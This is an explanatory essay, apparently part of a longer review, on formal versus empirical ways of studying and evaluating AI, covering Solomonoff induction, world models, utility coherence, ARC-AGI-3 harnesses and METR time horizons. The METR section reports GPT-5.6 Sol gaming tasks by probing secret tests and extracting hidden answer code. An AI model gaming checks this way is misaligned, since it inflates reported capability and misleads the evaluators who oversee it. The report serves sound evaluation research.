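The table's arguments for one kind of intelligence or for many therefore don't settle which method to use. Scientists may still have to discover the nature of a single kind by experiment, as chemists did with gold, and mathematicians can still prove theorems about each of many kinds. The number of kinds also doesn't determine whether a simple theory exists. Protein folding is a single problem that may have no compact theory, whereas Marr hoped to find compact theories for several separate parts of vision.

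## How does each view change the questions researchers ask?

Given a few words in an invented code, a language model can often decode the next one. A researcher who takes the formal view might ask what the best possible learner would conclude from those few words, while one who takes the empirical view would ask what the model does with them. Research on whether AI systems contain models of the world or have consistent goals divides in the same way.

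### Learning from examples in a prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The model's weights do not change while it reads the prompt, so whatever it learns lasts only as long as the conversation.

The formal ideal for this kind of learning is Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that AIXI uses. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). In the form given by *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), a string x has the total weight:

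M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next symbol is b is M(xb) / M(x), where xb is x followed by b.

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs fit. One is 5 bits long and repeats 01 forever, while the other is 9 bits long and prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, so the first counts 16 times as much, and the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 16/17, or about 94 per cent.

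If a 20-bit program produces the data, M always gives the string so far a weight of at least 2^(−20). Its total loss is therefore at most 20 bits, even over a million symbols. No predictor that a computer can run can guarantee this, because for each one there is a program that runs it and prints whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every symbol.

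Like AIXI, the ideal depends on a choice of universal machine. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) places the ideal among other learning methods, all of which need inductive biases, assumptions that help a learner in some circumstances and mislead it in others.

A trained network might come close to the ideal anyway, for a mathematical reason. For example, half of its training sequences might come from a two-headed coin and half from a fair one. After one head, the two-headed coin is twice as likely as the fair one, so the probability of another head is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 5/6. Five in six of the training sequences that begin with a head continue with another, so a network with the lowest possible average loss must assign a probability of 5/6 to another head, however it works inside. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) generalizes this result. If the training sequences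 came from random programs instead of coins, the best network would be performing Solomonoff induction.

Real networks only get near the lowest loss, and a network with a small average error can still have a large error in a particular environment. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied a predictor whose loss exceeds the ideal by an average of η bits per sequence. By Suwandi's account, they showed that its total extra error in an environment of complexity K can be as large as η × 2^K, apart from constant factors. If η is 0.001, that is about 0.03 when K is 5 and about 1,049 when K is 20. The error on one prediction cannot exceed 2 on this scale, so a bound of 1,049 is uninformative for sequences shorter than about 500 symbols.

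Li and Teng also proved that infinitely many environments do this badly. Their construction uses sequences with a very rare opening, so a network that goes wrong only after that opening loses almost nothing on average.

### Testing language models against the ideal

This mathematics doesn't determine whether a model trained on internet text behaves like the ideal. Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on joint AIXI, predicted that language models would do reasonably well at this without special training. In the discussion under *Agent foundations*, he cited two pieces of evidence and called the case "very loose".

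One was his own experiment, *LLM in-context learning as approximating Solomonoff* (2025). He used a tool from Google DeepMind to generate random programs, ran them within time limits, and kept 10,000 of their outputs as strings of 0s and 1s. He then had several sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, predict each string one symbol at a time. For comparison, he trained one network on similar program outputs, along with some Markov models, which predict each symbol from the last few.

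The specially trained network did best, but not by much, and every version of GPT-2 easily beat the Markov models. Larger versions did not consistently beat smaller ones, though they had a slight advantage on long strings. Wyeth, who had spent a week trying to prove the idea wrong, concluded that it was still unclear whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work on these strings.

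One reader pointed out that the result might require very little. If a model has a flexible internal language for describing patterns, that language will contain many more descriptions of simple patterns than of complicated ones. Even a model that guessed descriptions at random until one fitted would then favour simple patterns, and its predictions would somewhat resemble Solomonoff's.

Wyeth had taken a model trained on text and tested it on the outputs of programs. His other evidence, which he had not yet examined closely, comes from the reverse experiment in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025). Bloem trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the outputs of random computations and tested them on text. He made the training data, about 20 million strings, by passing random characters through small neural networks with random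 weights, often several times, which gives the noise some structure.

Without training on real data, the models predicted Wikipedia articles, a German book and two collections of computer code substantially better than a Markov model that saw the same preceding characters. Larger models did better on this real data. But the models did not beat the Markov model on most of the artificial test sets, and they failed to learn one in which six random bits are always followed by the same six bits in reverse. Bloem acknowledges that a truly universal predictor would have learned it easily.

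Bloem also took a model trained on 20 million artificial examples and trained it further on real text. It reached about the same final performance as a model trained only on real text, but needed about a million fewer real examples. So the theory led to a method that works to some extent, though this does not show that ordinary language models learned to predict in the same way.

Other experiments have given mixed results. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), transformers trained on problems of varying complexity had to interpret data that both a simple and a complex type of rule could explain. They chose the right level of complexity, as the coin argument predicts for a network trained on both types. But in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025), models that had to learn small, randomly generated languages from examples in a prompt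 did worse than simple statistical models that only match short groups of symbols.

### Where models depart from the ideal

A model can look like the ideal learner on data that cruder methods also predict well. Researchers learn more by working out the ideal learner's answer in each case and then examining the model's mistakes. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, made this possible by using a programming language with only five instructions. They listed every valid program of up to 13 instructions, about 86 million programs, and gave shorter ones more weight. They could then calculate exactly what a learner with these weights should conclude from any set of examples.

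In one test, a model sees example inputs and outputs of a hidden program and must give the output for a new input. The ideal learner was right 98 per cent of the time after four examples and always right after five. The language models averaged 62 per cent after eight examples, although the best reached 92 per cent.

When the models were wrong, 41 per cent of their answers exactly copied an output they had already seen, and this rose to 70 per cent after eight examples. Only 2.8 per cent of the wrong answers matched the one the ideal learner rated most likely. That figure has to be fairly low because the ideal learner's top answer is usually correct, so the copying is the clearer sign that the models were using a shortcut.

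A further example also turned some of the models' right answers into wrong ones. This happened 6,545 times across the tests, compared with 13,702 changes from wrong to right. An ideal learner can lose a correct answer in the same way. Suppose it gives the true rule a probability of 30 per cent and two false rules 30 and 40 per cent, and the first false rule agrees with the true one about the next question. The learner answers correctly, with 60 per cent confidence. If the next example eliminates that false rule, the true rule rises to 43 per cent and the remaining false one to 57 per cent. The learner then switches to a wrong answer, even though it is closer to identifying the true rule.

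Ozelim and Zenil's ideal learner lost one correct answer for every nine it gained, and it always recovered. The language models lost one for every two they gained, and in 24 per cent of the cases where a model had been right at some point, it was wrong after the last example.

Ozelim and Zenil also compared probabilities, with a less certain result. In 78 of 81 runs, the models' predictions were further from the ideal learner's than random guessing was. But the models were told only that some fixed program had produced the data, not which language it was in or how programs were weighted. The researchers had also deliberately chosen varied test strings, many of which had low probability under the ideal learner. On the strings that models had to continue, the ideal learner did worse than random guessing: its loss was 2.65 bits per symbol, against 1.59. A model whose predictions differ from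 the ideal learner's may therefore just reflect different and equally reasonable assumptions about programs.

The copying result needed both mathematical and experimental work. Ozelim and Zenil had to calculate what the five examples implied to know that five were enough. Without this calculation, a tester might have blamed the models' errors on too little evidence. But the theory of ideal prediction gives no reason to expect a learner to repeat an answer it has just read, so finding this behavior required testing the models.

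### Models of the world

A thermostat can keep a room warm without representing the room. A general agent, which has to achieve many different goals, may need a world model that predicts the results of its actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens et al. (2025) asked whether a general agent could do without one. They proved that it could not and gave a procedure for recovering the model from the agent.

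It may seem strange that a theorem can establish what is inside a system nobody has opened. In an invented example, an agent pulls a lever that sometimes opens a box, and an observer wants to know how likely the agent thinks this is. The observer asks for ten pulls and offers the agent a choice of two goals, which it must make before it starts:

- The box opens at most k times.
- The box opens more than k times.

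An agent trying to succeed will choose the more likely goal. If it chooses "more than 6" successes in 10 pulls over "at most 6", but "at most 7" over "more than 7", it is acting as if the lever works between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. With 100 pulls, a similar switch between 69 and 70 would narrow the range to about 69.4 to 70.4 per cent. An observer can therefore learn the agent's estimate from its choices alone. If the agent is also good at achieving these goals, its estimate must be close to the lever's true success rate.

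The example works only under certain assumptions:

- The lever works with the same probability every time.
- The observer can give the agent goals, and the agent tries to achieve them.
- The agent does almost as well as possible at all the goals in the list, and not just at one or two.
- Some of the goals take many steps. With a single pull, the agent's choice would show only whether it thinks the lever works more than half the time.

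Richens and colleagues state their conclusion in the same conditional form, for "any sufficiently capable and general goal-directed agent". They leave recovering models on a larger scale or in more general environments to later work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes the claim for agents that cannot observe everything and for settings that involve chance. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent's choices depend on its internal activity, so the model must be encoded there. This gives mechanistic interpretability researchers a reason to expect to find one.

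In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied a network that predicts the paths of planets very accurately to find out whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, in which the force of gravity between two bodies falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles. Accurate predictions could not answer this question, so they developed an "inductive bias probe", which gives a network a small amount of new information and tests how it extrapolates. The way it extrapolates shows the assumptions behind its predictions.

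If the network Vafa and colleagues tested had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have extrapolated to the correct forces, but it did not. When they searched for a formula to describe the forces it predicted, they got a nonsensical law. They also found that networks that scored higher on such probes performed better after further training on new tasks that depend on the same underlying model.

A network can make good predictions about orbits with a bad understanding of forces. Suppose a planet moves around a circle at a steady 60 degrees per step. Its next position is its current position minus its previous one, coordinate by coordinate. From (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), the rule correctly gives (−0.5, 0.866). A similar rule works for any steady circular orbit once the angle is known, and a network can work out the angle from three earlier positions. The rule doesn't include mass, distance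 or force, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the planet started twice as far from its sun, whereas Newton's law implies that the planet would move only about 21 degrees per step.

### Why the theorem and the experiment agree

The theorem does not apply to the orbit network, which has one task, takes no actions, and pursues no goals that an observer could vary. The network result therefore does not contradict the theorem, even though a quick reading suggests that one paper claims capable systems must contain world models and the other claims that a capable system lacks one.

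The two papers also use "world model" for different things. In the lever example, the agent needs the right probability but doesn't need to know why the lever sticks. A huge table of what follows from each action in each situation would be enough. By that standard, the orbit network has a fairly good model of the paths it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues were looking for a more compact model that would also apply to new questions, as Newton's model does.

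Suwandi explains why training can leave this gap. A network with the lowest possible loss must make the right predictions in every situation that occurs in training, but its loss is the same whatever it predicts elsewhere. This matters more for agents than for systems that only predict, because an agent's actions affect which situations it meets. An agent that plans with a learned model tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates, and these may have been rare in training. In the worst case, if the agent meets a situation 100 times as often as it occurred in the training data, the bound on the model's error there grows by a factor of 100.

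Researchers could combine the two results in one experiment. They could train an agent to steer a spacecraft to any target in many differently arranged solar systems. If it succeeded almost everywhere, its choices would have to reveal accurate predictions of how each engine burst changes the spacecraft's path. The theorem doesn't determine whether those predictions come from something like Newton's law or from a large collection of special cases, so researchers could use a probe like Vafa and colleagues' to find out.

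### What coherence arguments prove about goals

People often describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Coherence arguments, the simplest of which is the money pump, are meant to show that any sensible agent will act as if it had a utility function.

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and that it will pay $1 to exchange any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and $10. A trader offers a cherry for the apple and $1, then a banana for the cherry and $1, then an apple for the banana and $1. The agent accepts every offer. It now has the same apple and $7, and the trader can start again.

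No utility function fits this agent, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's. If the agent instead ranked the three fruits in order, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 would fit, and no series of trades it liked could leave it with the fruit it started with and less money.

If an agent prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a cherry, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe its ranking, but so do 100, 2 and 1. The difference matters only when the agent must choose between a banana and a gamble with an equal chance of an apple or a cherry. The banana and the gamble are equally good on the first set of numbers, while on the second the gamble is worth 50.5 and the banana only 2. A ranking alone therefore doesn't determine a utility function that covers gambles. That requires further assumptions about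 how the agent compares risks, and arguments to support them.

An agent with circular preferences can also avoid the money pump if it foresees the trader's plan, refuses the first offer and keeps its $10. It doesn't have to change its preferences to do this. The argument shows that such an agent is exploitable if it considers each trade separately and the trader keeps making offers. It leaves open whether the agent will ever meet such a trader and whether training will make its preferences non-circular.

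The argument also assumes that the agent can compare any two options. Someone might have no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Tokyo, and still have none if the Paris job paid $100 more. If the jobs seemed equally good to them, the extra $100 would decide it, so they must be unable to compare the two. They could swap the better-paid Paris job for the one in Tokyo, and then swap that for the original Paris job, losing $100. They can avoid being exploited in this way by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up, yet no single number for each job describes their preferences.

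Finally, the argument depends on what counts as an outcome. If the agent enjoys trading fruit and thinks $3 is a fair price for the fun, it has lost nothing it cares about. If an outcome can be an entire history of events, then any behaviour fits some utility function, so knowing that an agent has one doesn't help predict what it will do. Someone has to decide which outcomes the agent cares about, and the argument gives no way to do so.

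Altair claims that agent foundations needs theorems more than experiments. One critic, who had seen many bad arguments for treating agents as if they maximised utility, asked whether Altair knew exactly what coherence arguments prove about behaviour, and whether Altair could find out without new data. What the arguments prove is a question for mathematicians, but the proof cannot show whether any particular system has coherent preferences.

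### Measuring the preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for coherent preferences in language models. They asked models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios and checked whether a consistent utility function could describe the choices. The fit was better for more capable models. They concluded that value systems were emerging in these models, and that developers might have to change those values as well as the models' visible behaviour.

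A language model doesn't always make the same choice, so researchers need a way to fit utilities to choices that vary. One common formula is the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to benchmark scores. Here, the curve uses the difference between two outcomes' utilities instead of the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty.

If a model chooses outcome A over outcome B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time, the formula implies that it should choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. A model that chose C more often than A would not fit the formula.

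A simpler check is to count circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three options make three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of choices, and two of them are circular. A model that answered at random would therefore have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options. If the rate were much lower, the model's choices would have some order.

A model's answers may be consistent for reasons that have nothing to do with values. Suppose a researcher always lists the options alphabetically and a model always picks the first one. It will choose A over B, B over C and A over C. These choices contain no cycles, so a utility function will fit them perfectly. If the researcher asks every question in both orders, the model will pick each option half the time and the apparent preference will disappear.

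This is why critics ask whether such preferences are stable as well as coherent. A stable preference should stay the same when the order of the options, the wording of the question, or the rest of the conversation changes. It should also stay the same when the model can say it has no preference, because a model that must choose between two options will pick one even if it prefers neither.

Ozelim and Zenil tested the reasoning of three models, running each on two software systems with the same weights, the same prompts and no deliberate randomness. When both systems gave an answer, the answers were identical in only 18 to 36 per cent of cases. The study did not test preferences, but it gives researchers another reason to check whether the software is partly responsible when they find that a model prefers one outcome over others.

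Even a stable and coherent set of answers would have more than one explanation. If people ask a capable model which of two cities is larger, its answers will form a consistent ranking, and a better model's ranking will be more consistent, but this doesn't show that either model wants cities to be large. Similarly, a model trained on human writing may know how good or bad people consider different outcomes and answer from that knowledge. Coherence would then increase with capability, as Mazeika and colleagues found, even if the model had no values of its own.

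A stronger test would examine what a model does when it is not being asked about its preferences. A researcher could give it a long task in which it can bring about an outcome it favoured in its answers, but only by doing extra work, and vary the amount of work. If the model did more work for outcomes with higher utilities, that would be evidence that the utilities help to explain its behaviour. The money pump argument cannot provide that evidence, because it applies equally to an agent that acts on its own values and to one that follows somebody else's ranking.

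### Conditions and whether systems meet them

In all three problems, researchers who take the formal view ask what must be true of any system that meets a certain condition. A network that minimises its average loss must predict like the ideal learner for its training data. An agent that achieves enough different goals must contain a world model, and one that trades step by step must avoid circular preferences or risk losing money. Researchers who take the empirical view ask whether actual systems meet the condition, and how. Different methods can meet the same condition, as the table of results and Newton's law both do for the spacecraft.

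Researchers can also apply the theorem in reverse. If an agent's choices reveal no accurate world model in an environment where the theorem's other assumptions hold, the agent cannot be good at a wide range of goals there, even if it did well on the few it was tested on. Researchers can therefore predict that it will fail at some goals they haven't tested.

This reasoning depends on how closely the system meets the condition. Real systems nearly always meet such conditions only approximately, and Li and Teng's result shows that an approximate match can conceal important differences. A mathematician can work out how much a small departure might matter, but only measurements can show how large the departure is and in which situations it occurs.

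## How should AI systems be judged on each view?

Researchers who take the formal view want a proof that an AI system meets some condition, a limit on how badly it can perform, or a measure of how far it is from a defined optimum. Those who take the empirical view want a test that measures what it is meant to measure, predicts how the system will perform on new tasks, and gives the same result when others repeat it. They also want to know what causes the system's behaviour.

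A system can meet one standard and fail the other. Russell and Subramanian's postcode reader provably runs the best sequence of networks for the figures it is given, but if those figures are wrong, it may do worse than a single network. AlphaFold's predictions usually match laboratory measurements, but nobody has proved a limit on its error for a new protein.

### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof. He did this for strangers as well as for his owner, so the result was repeatable. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and put blinkers on Hans so he could not see the questioner. In both cases Hans usually failed. Questioners had been unknowingly tensing as he tapped and relaxing when he reached the right number, and Hans had learned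 to stop when they relaxed.

The tapping lacked construct validity as a test of arithmetic. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Repeating the test would not have revealed the problem. Pfungst found it by thinking of another explanation for the horse's success and changing the conditions so that the two explanations predicted different results.

Researchers who study animals and infants constantly have to rule out other explanations for what their subjects do, because the subjects can't explain how they reached an answer. To test whether a dog understands pointing, an experimenter can rub food on both cups so that the dog can't choose by smell. A parent with a baby on their lap may wear a blindfold to avoid influencing the baby's choice. If babies reach for a puppet that has just helped another puppet, they may like helpers, or they may like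 red things or things on the left, so experimenters vary the colours and positions.

Language models can pick up cues too. The right answer in a multiple-choice test may tend to be the longest, or the model may have seen the questions in training. A tester can shorten the right answers, or write new questions of the same kind, and check whether the score falls. Melanie Mitchell has urged AI researchers to borrow controls from work on animals and infants. In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed language model benchmarks for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

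### Chollet's definition

A test can have good controls and still measure the wrong thing if its designers have the wrong idea of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that most AI tests measured skill, which a developer can buy with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking account of three quantities:

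- Priors: how much the system already knows about the task when it starts.
- Experience: how much relevant new information it receives while learning.
- Generalization difficulty: how much of the solution is still missing after one combines the system's initial knowledge with the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

Chollet measures all three with Kolmogorov complexity, as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough. In outline, each task contributes:

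skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over the ways training might go, multiplies that average by a value for the task, and averages the results over all tasks.

Suppose two learners solve a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The first starts with 100 bits of relevant knowledge, gains 300 more in training, and faces a test for which 400 bits are missing. If skill and value both equal 1, it scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1. The second starts with 500 bits and also gains 300, and because it knew more, only 200 bits are missing. It scores 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.25. The two learners are equally skilled, but on this task the first counts as four times as intelligent.

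Chollet thinks the simplest rule that fits the data is not always the best preparation for new data. In one of his examples, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". A very short rule that answers "true" if x is greater than 0 fits both points, but it fails on the next one, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one. This shows that the shortest rule can fail, but not that longer ones are generally safer, since the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong if the label of −0.1 had been "false".

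Chollet offers his definition as one useful definition among many possible ones, much as Carnap would have wanted. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at an absolute scale because he thinks human intelligence suits only a small part of all conceivable tasks, and that people would not recognise intelligence that had no tasks in common with theirs. He therefore lets the tester choose the range of tasks and the value of each, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights depend on a reference machine. The program lengths in Chollet's definition also depend on a reference machine, and nobody can compute them exactly.

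*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but questions whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it. An old doctor who learns new techniques slowly may still make excellent diagnoses. Many people would call that intelligence, while Chollet would call it skill that intelligence produced earlier.

### What the ARC tests leave out

Chollet published a test alongside his definition of intelligence, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. It had 1,000 puzzles, each with about three pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the second grid of each pair completes a symmetrical pattern in the first. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the answer for a new grid within three attempts. The score is the share of puzzles solved.

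Chollet's test follows the spirit of his definition. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet considers innate in humans, such as the concepts of an object, a goal, a small number and a simple shape. Every test-taker gets the same few examples, and Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. But the score does not account for priors, experience or generalization difficulty, so it neither calculates nor estimates the value of Chollet's formula. Chollet acknowledged that he had not measured how much generalization the puzzles required, or shown that success on them predicts success at anything else.

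He also recommended against using such a test on systems with more extensive prior knowledge than the test assumes, which seems to exclude every language model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a sign of such knowledge in Google's Gemini 3. The foundation gave the model some puzzles as grids of numbers, without naming the test or mentioning colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for them, so its training data almost certainly included ARC material. This doesn't prove that it had memorised any answers. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, and the foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not.

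The score also does not measure efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which measures efficiency again, by counting actions. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid, and the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. If a fairly typical successful human needs h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, the system's score for the level is (h/a)², up to a cap. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

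The designers also built in controls like Pfungst's. They required that a player making random moves solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for the introductory levels. To check that two games were different enough, they wrote a program to solve each and then looked for a single program that solved both. If that program was no more than half as long as the two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. This check applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, but the designers did not use it to define the score.

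The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that an average person would score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

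Counting only actions is also a choice about what efficiency means. A system loses no points for long or expensive computation between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels in one set of tests, and about half as many on average. Those tests cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games in the set, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. Astra was therefore more efficient than people in actions but much less efficient in money. Chollet's paper listed time, energy, computation and risk as other things a learner might economise on, but his definition does not specify how to trade one against another.

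The result about actions did settle a factual question. Before the launch, the foundation had predicted that even when AI systems solved a game, they would need far more exploration than people, but this was not true of Astra.

### One model, two scores

A language model cannot take a test like this on its own. It needs a harness, the software that shows it each frame, passes on its moves and decides how much of the past it can see. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested Astra on the 55 games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record when it gets too long. Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent on the first and 99.9 per cent on the second. These used different settings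 for how much the model reasons, but the gap was wide at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 per cent | 98.6 per cent |
| High | 54.8 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Low | 17.5 per cent | 98.0 per cent |
| None | 35.2 per cent | 96.7 per cent |

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the two columns do not conflict. A policy chooses each action from everything the agent has seen so far, so a model follows one policy when it keeps its reasoning and another when it doesn't. Chollet's formula also treats the two versions as different systems, because he counts the rule for updating memory as part of the system. But neither definition determines which version the name "GPT-6 Astra" should refer to.

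OpenAI and ARC Prize have disagreed about how to test models. OpenAI recommends using the settings in its own products, since customers get those settings. It also gains from higher scores. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. These are choices about what to measure, so no experiment will show which setup is the true meaning of "the model". ARC Prize now reports both scores.

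Other parts of the dispute are factual, such as whether a harness gives the model the solution. Early in 2026, ARC Prize refused to use any harness for its official scores, partly because of a test with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a variant of one game, the model scored 0 per cent alone and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers had built for a few of the public games. On a different game, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. The harness contained its designers' understanding of particular games, so the high score partly measured what they knew. The memory features in the Provider Adapter harness are general, and OpenAI uses them elsewhere. Researchers could check whether they help as much on long tasks unrelated to puzzles.

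Another factual question is how much better Astra is than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many news stories, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is still a very large improvement, but part of the gain reported in the headlines came from the change of harness.

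Comparing the two harnesses also shows that some of the failure on ARC-AGI-3 came from models losing information, which a reader could easily have mistaken for poor reasoning about unfamiliar situations. Models scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark was released. OpenAI later found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and eventually its record of the earliest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

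Part of the difficulty may have been perception. A person looks at a coloured picture, while the model receives each frame as text. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) states that perception rather than planning governs results on the test. ARC Prize had argued against this explanation in March, pointing out that Opus 4.6 could solve a game from the same text with the right harness. But a model that can read a frame when told what to look for may still be unable to pick out the important shapes on its own. A better experiment would give one model the same games as text, as pictures and as lists of objects, with everything else unchanged.

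Although Astra scored 99.9 per cent, ARC Prize does not claim that it is AGI, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, so they cover very few of the skills humans can acquire. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, warns that a test of this sort may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. People can choose whether their definition of AGI includes open-ended work, such as running a business or starting a new line of research, but finding out how well Astra does such work requires testing.

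### Three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit group that tests AI systems, ran into a similar difficulty when it measured Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If an agent succeeds at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 20 per cent of tasks that take a week and a half of work, its horizon is eight hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the agent can keep running. The agent might do an eight-hour task in 20 minutes.

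Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests were. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

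| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

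If an agent solves four of ten long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three, its reported success rate depends on how the tester scores the cheating. The rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent if the tester drops those three tasks. Cheating on a task doesn't show whether the agent could have done it honestly. If the agent had been unable to cheat, it might have solved none, some or all of the three, so its honest success rate lies somewhere between 40 and 70 per cent.

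The disagreement about definition is over what the time horizon should measure. A company that wants reliable software should treat a stolen answer as a failure, while someone concerned about break-ins may see it as a worrying success. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the stolen answer would simply earn a reward.

How Sol would have done without cheating is a question of fact, and METR could learn more about it by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again. It could also vary the instructions, since it thinks the wording of a task influences how often models cheat. Meanwhile, METR relied on OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and on the long-term trend. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, which counts against the figure of 270 hours.

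The post also shows why outside replication matters. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what it published. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

### A score for general intelligence

AI systems can also be judged against a psychological model of human abilities. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used such a model to define AGI in 2025. Their definition divides general intelligence into separate abilities and gives a system a score for each, along with a weighted total. The separate scores show where a system is weak, which is an advantage over testing it on a single class of puzzle. Critics have objected to the weights.

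The weights matter more for machines than for people. In an invented test of knowledge, reasoning and memory for new facts, system A scores 90, 90 and 0, and system B scores 60 on all three. B averages 60 under any weights. A also averages 60 with equal weights, but it averages 45 if memory counts double and 67.5 if knowledge counts double. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the ranking, as changing the reference machine can in the definition of universal intelligence.

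Among people, abilities tend to rise and fall together, so a weighted average of scores loses less information, and moderate changes in the weights seldom matter much. A person who couldn't remember anything new would find it hard to acquire a lot of knowledge. A language model can have that knowledge without being able to form new memories, because it acquired the knowledge in training and its parameters don't change afterwards. Ilić and Gignac tested whether the human structure of abilities fit language models and found that it did not. Psychologists can still supply a good list of abilities to test, but their evidence about people can't justify adding a machine's scores together.

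Pluralists would not add the domain scores together. Oldenburg and colleagues describe evaluating each domain separately as a mark of pluralism, and they class ARC-AGI as realist because it combines results across tasks. A buyer choosing a system for one job does not have to settle that argument. If the job depends on remembering a customer's earlier requests, A's memory score of 0 is more useful than its total.

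### Proofs and evidence of safety

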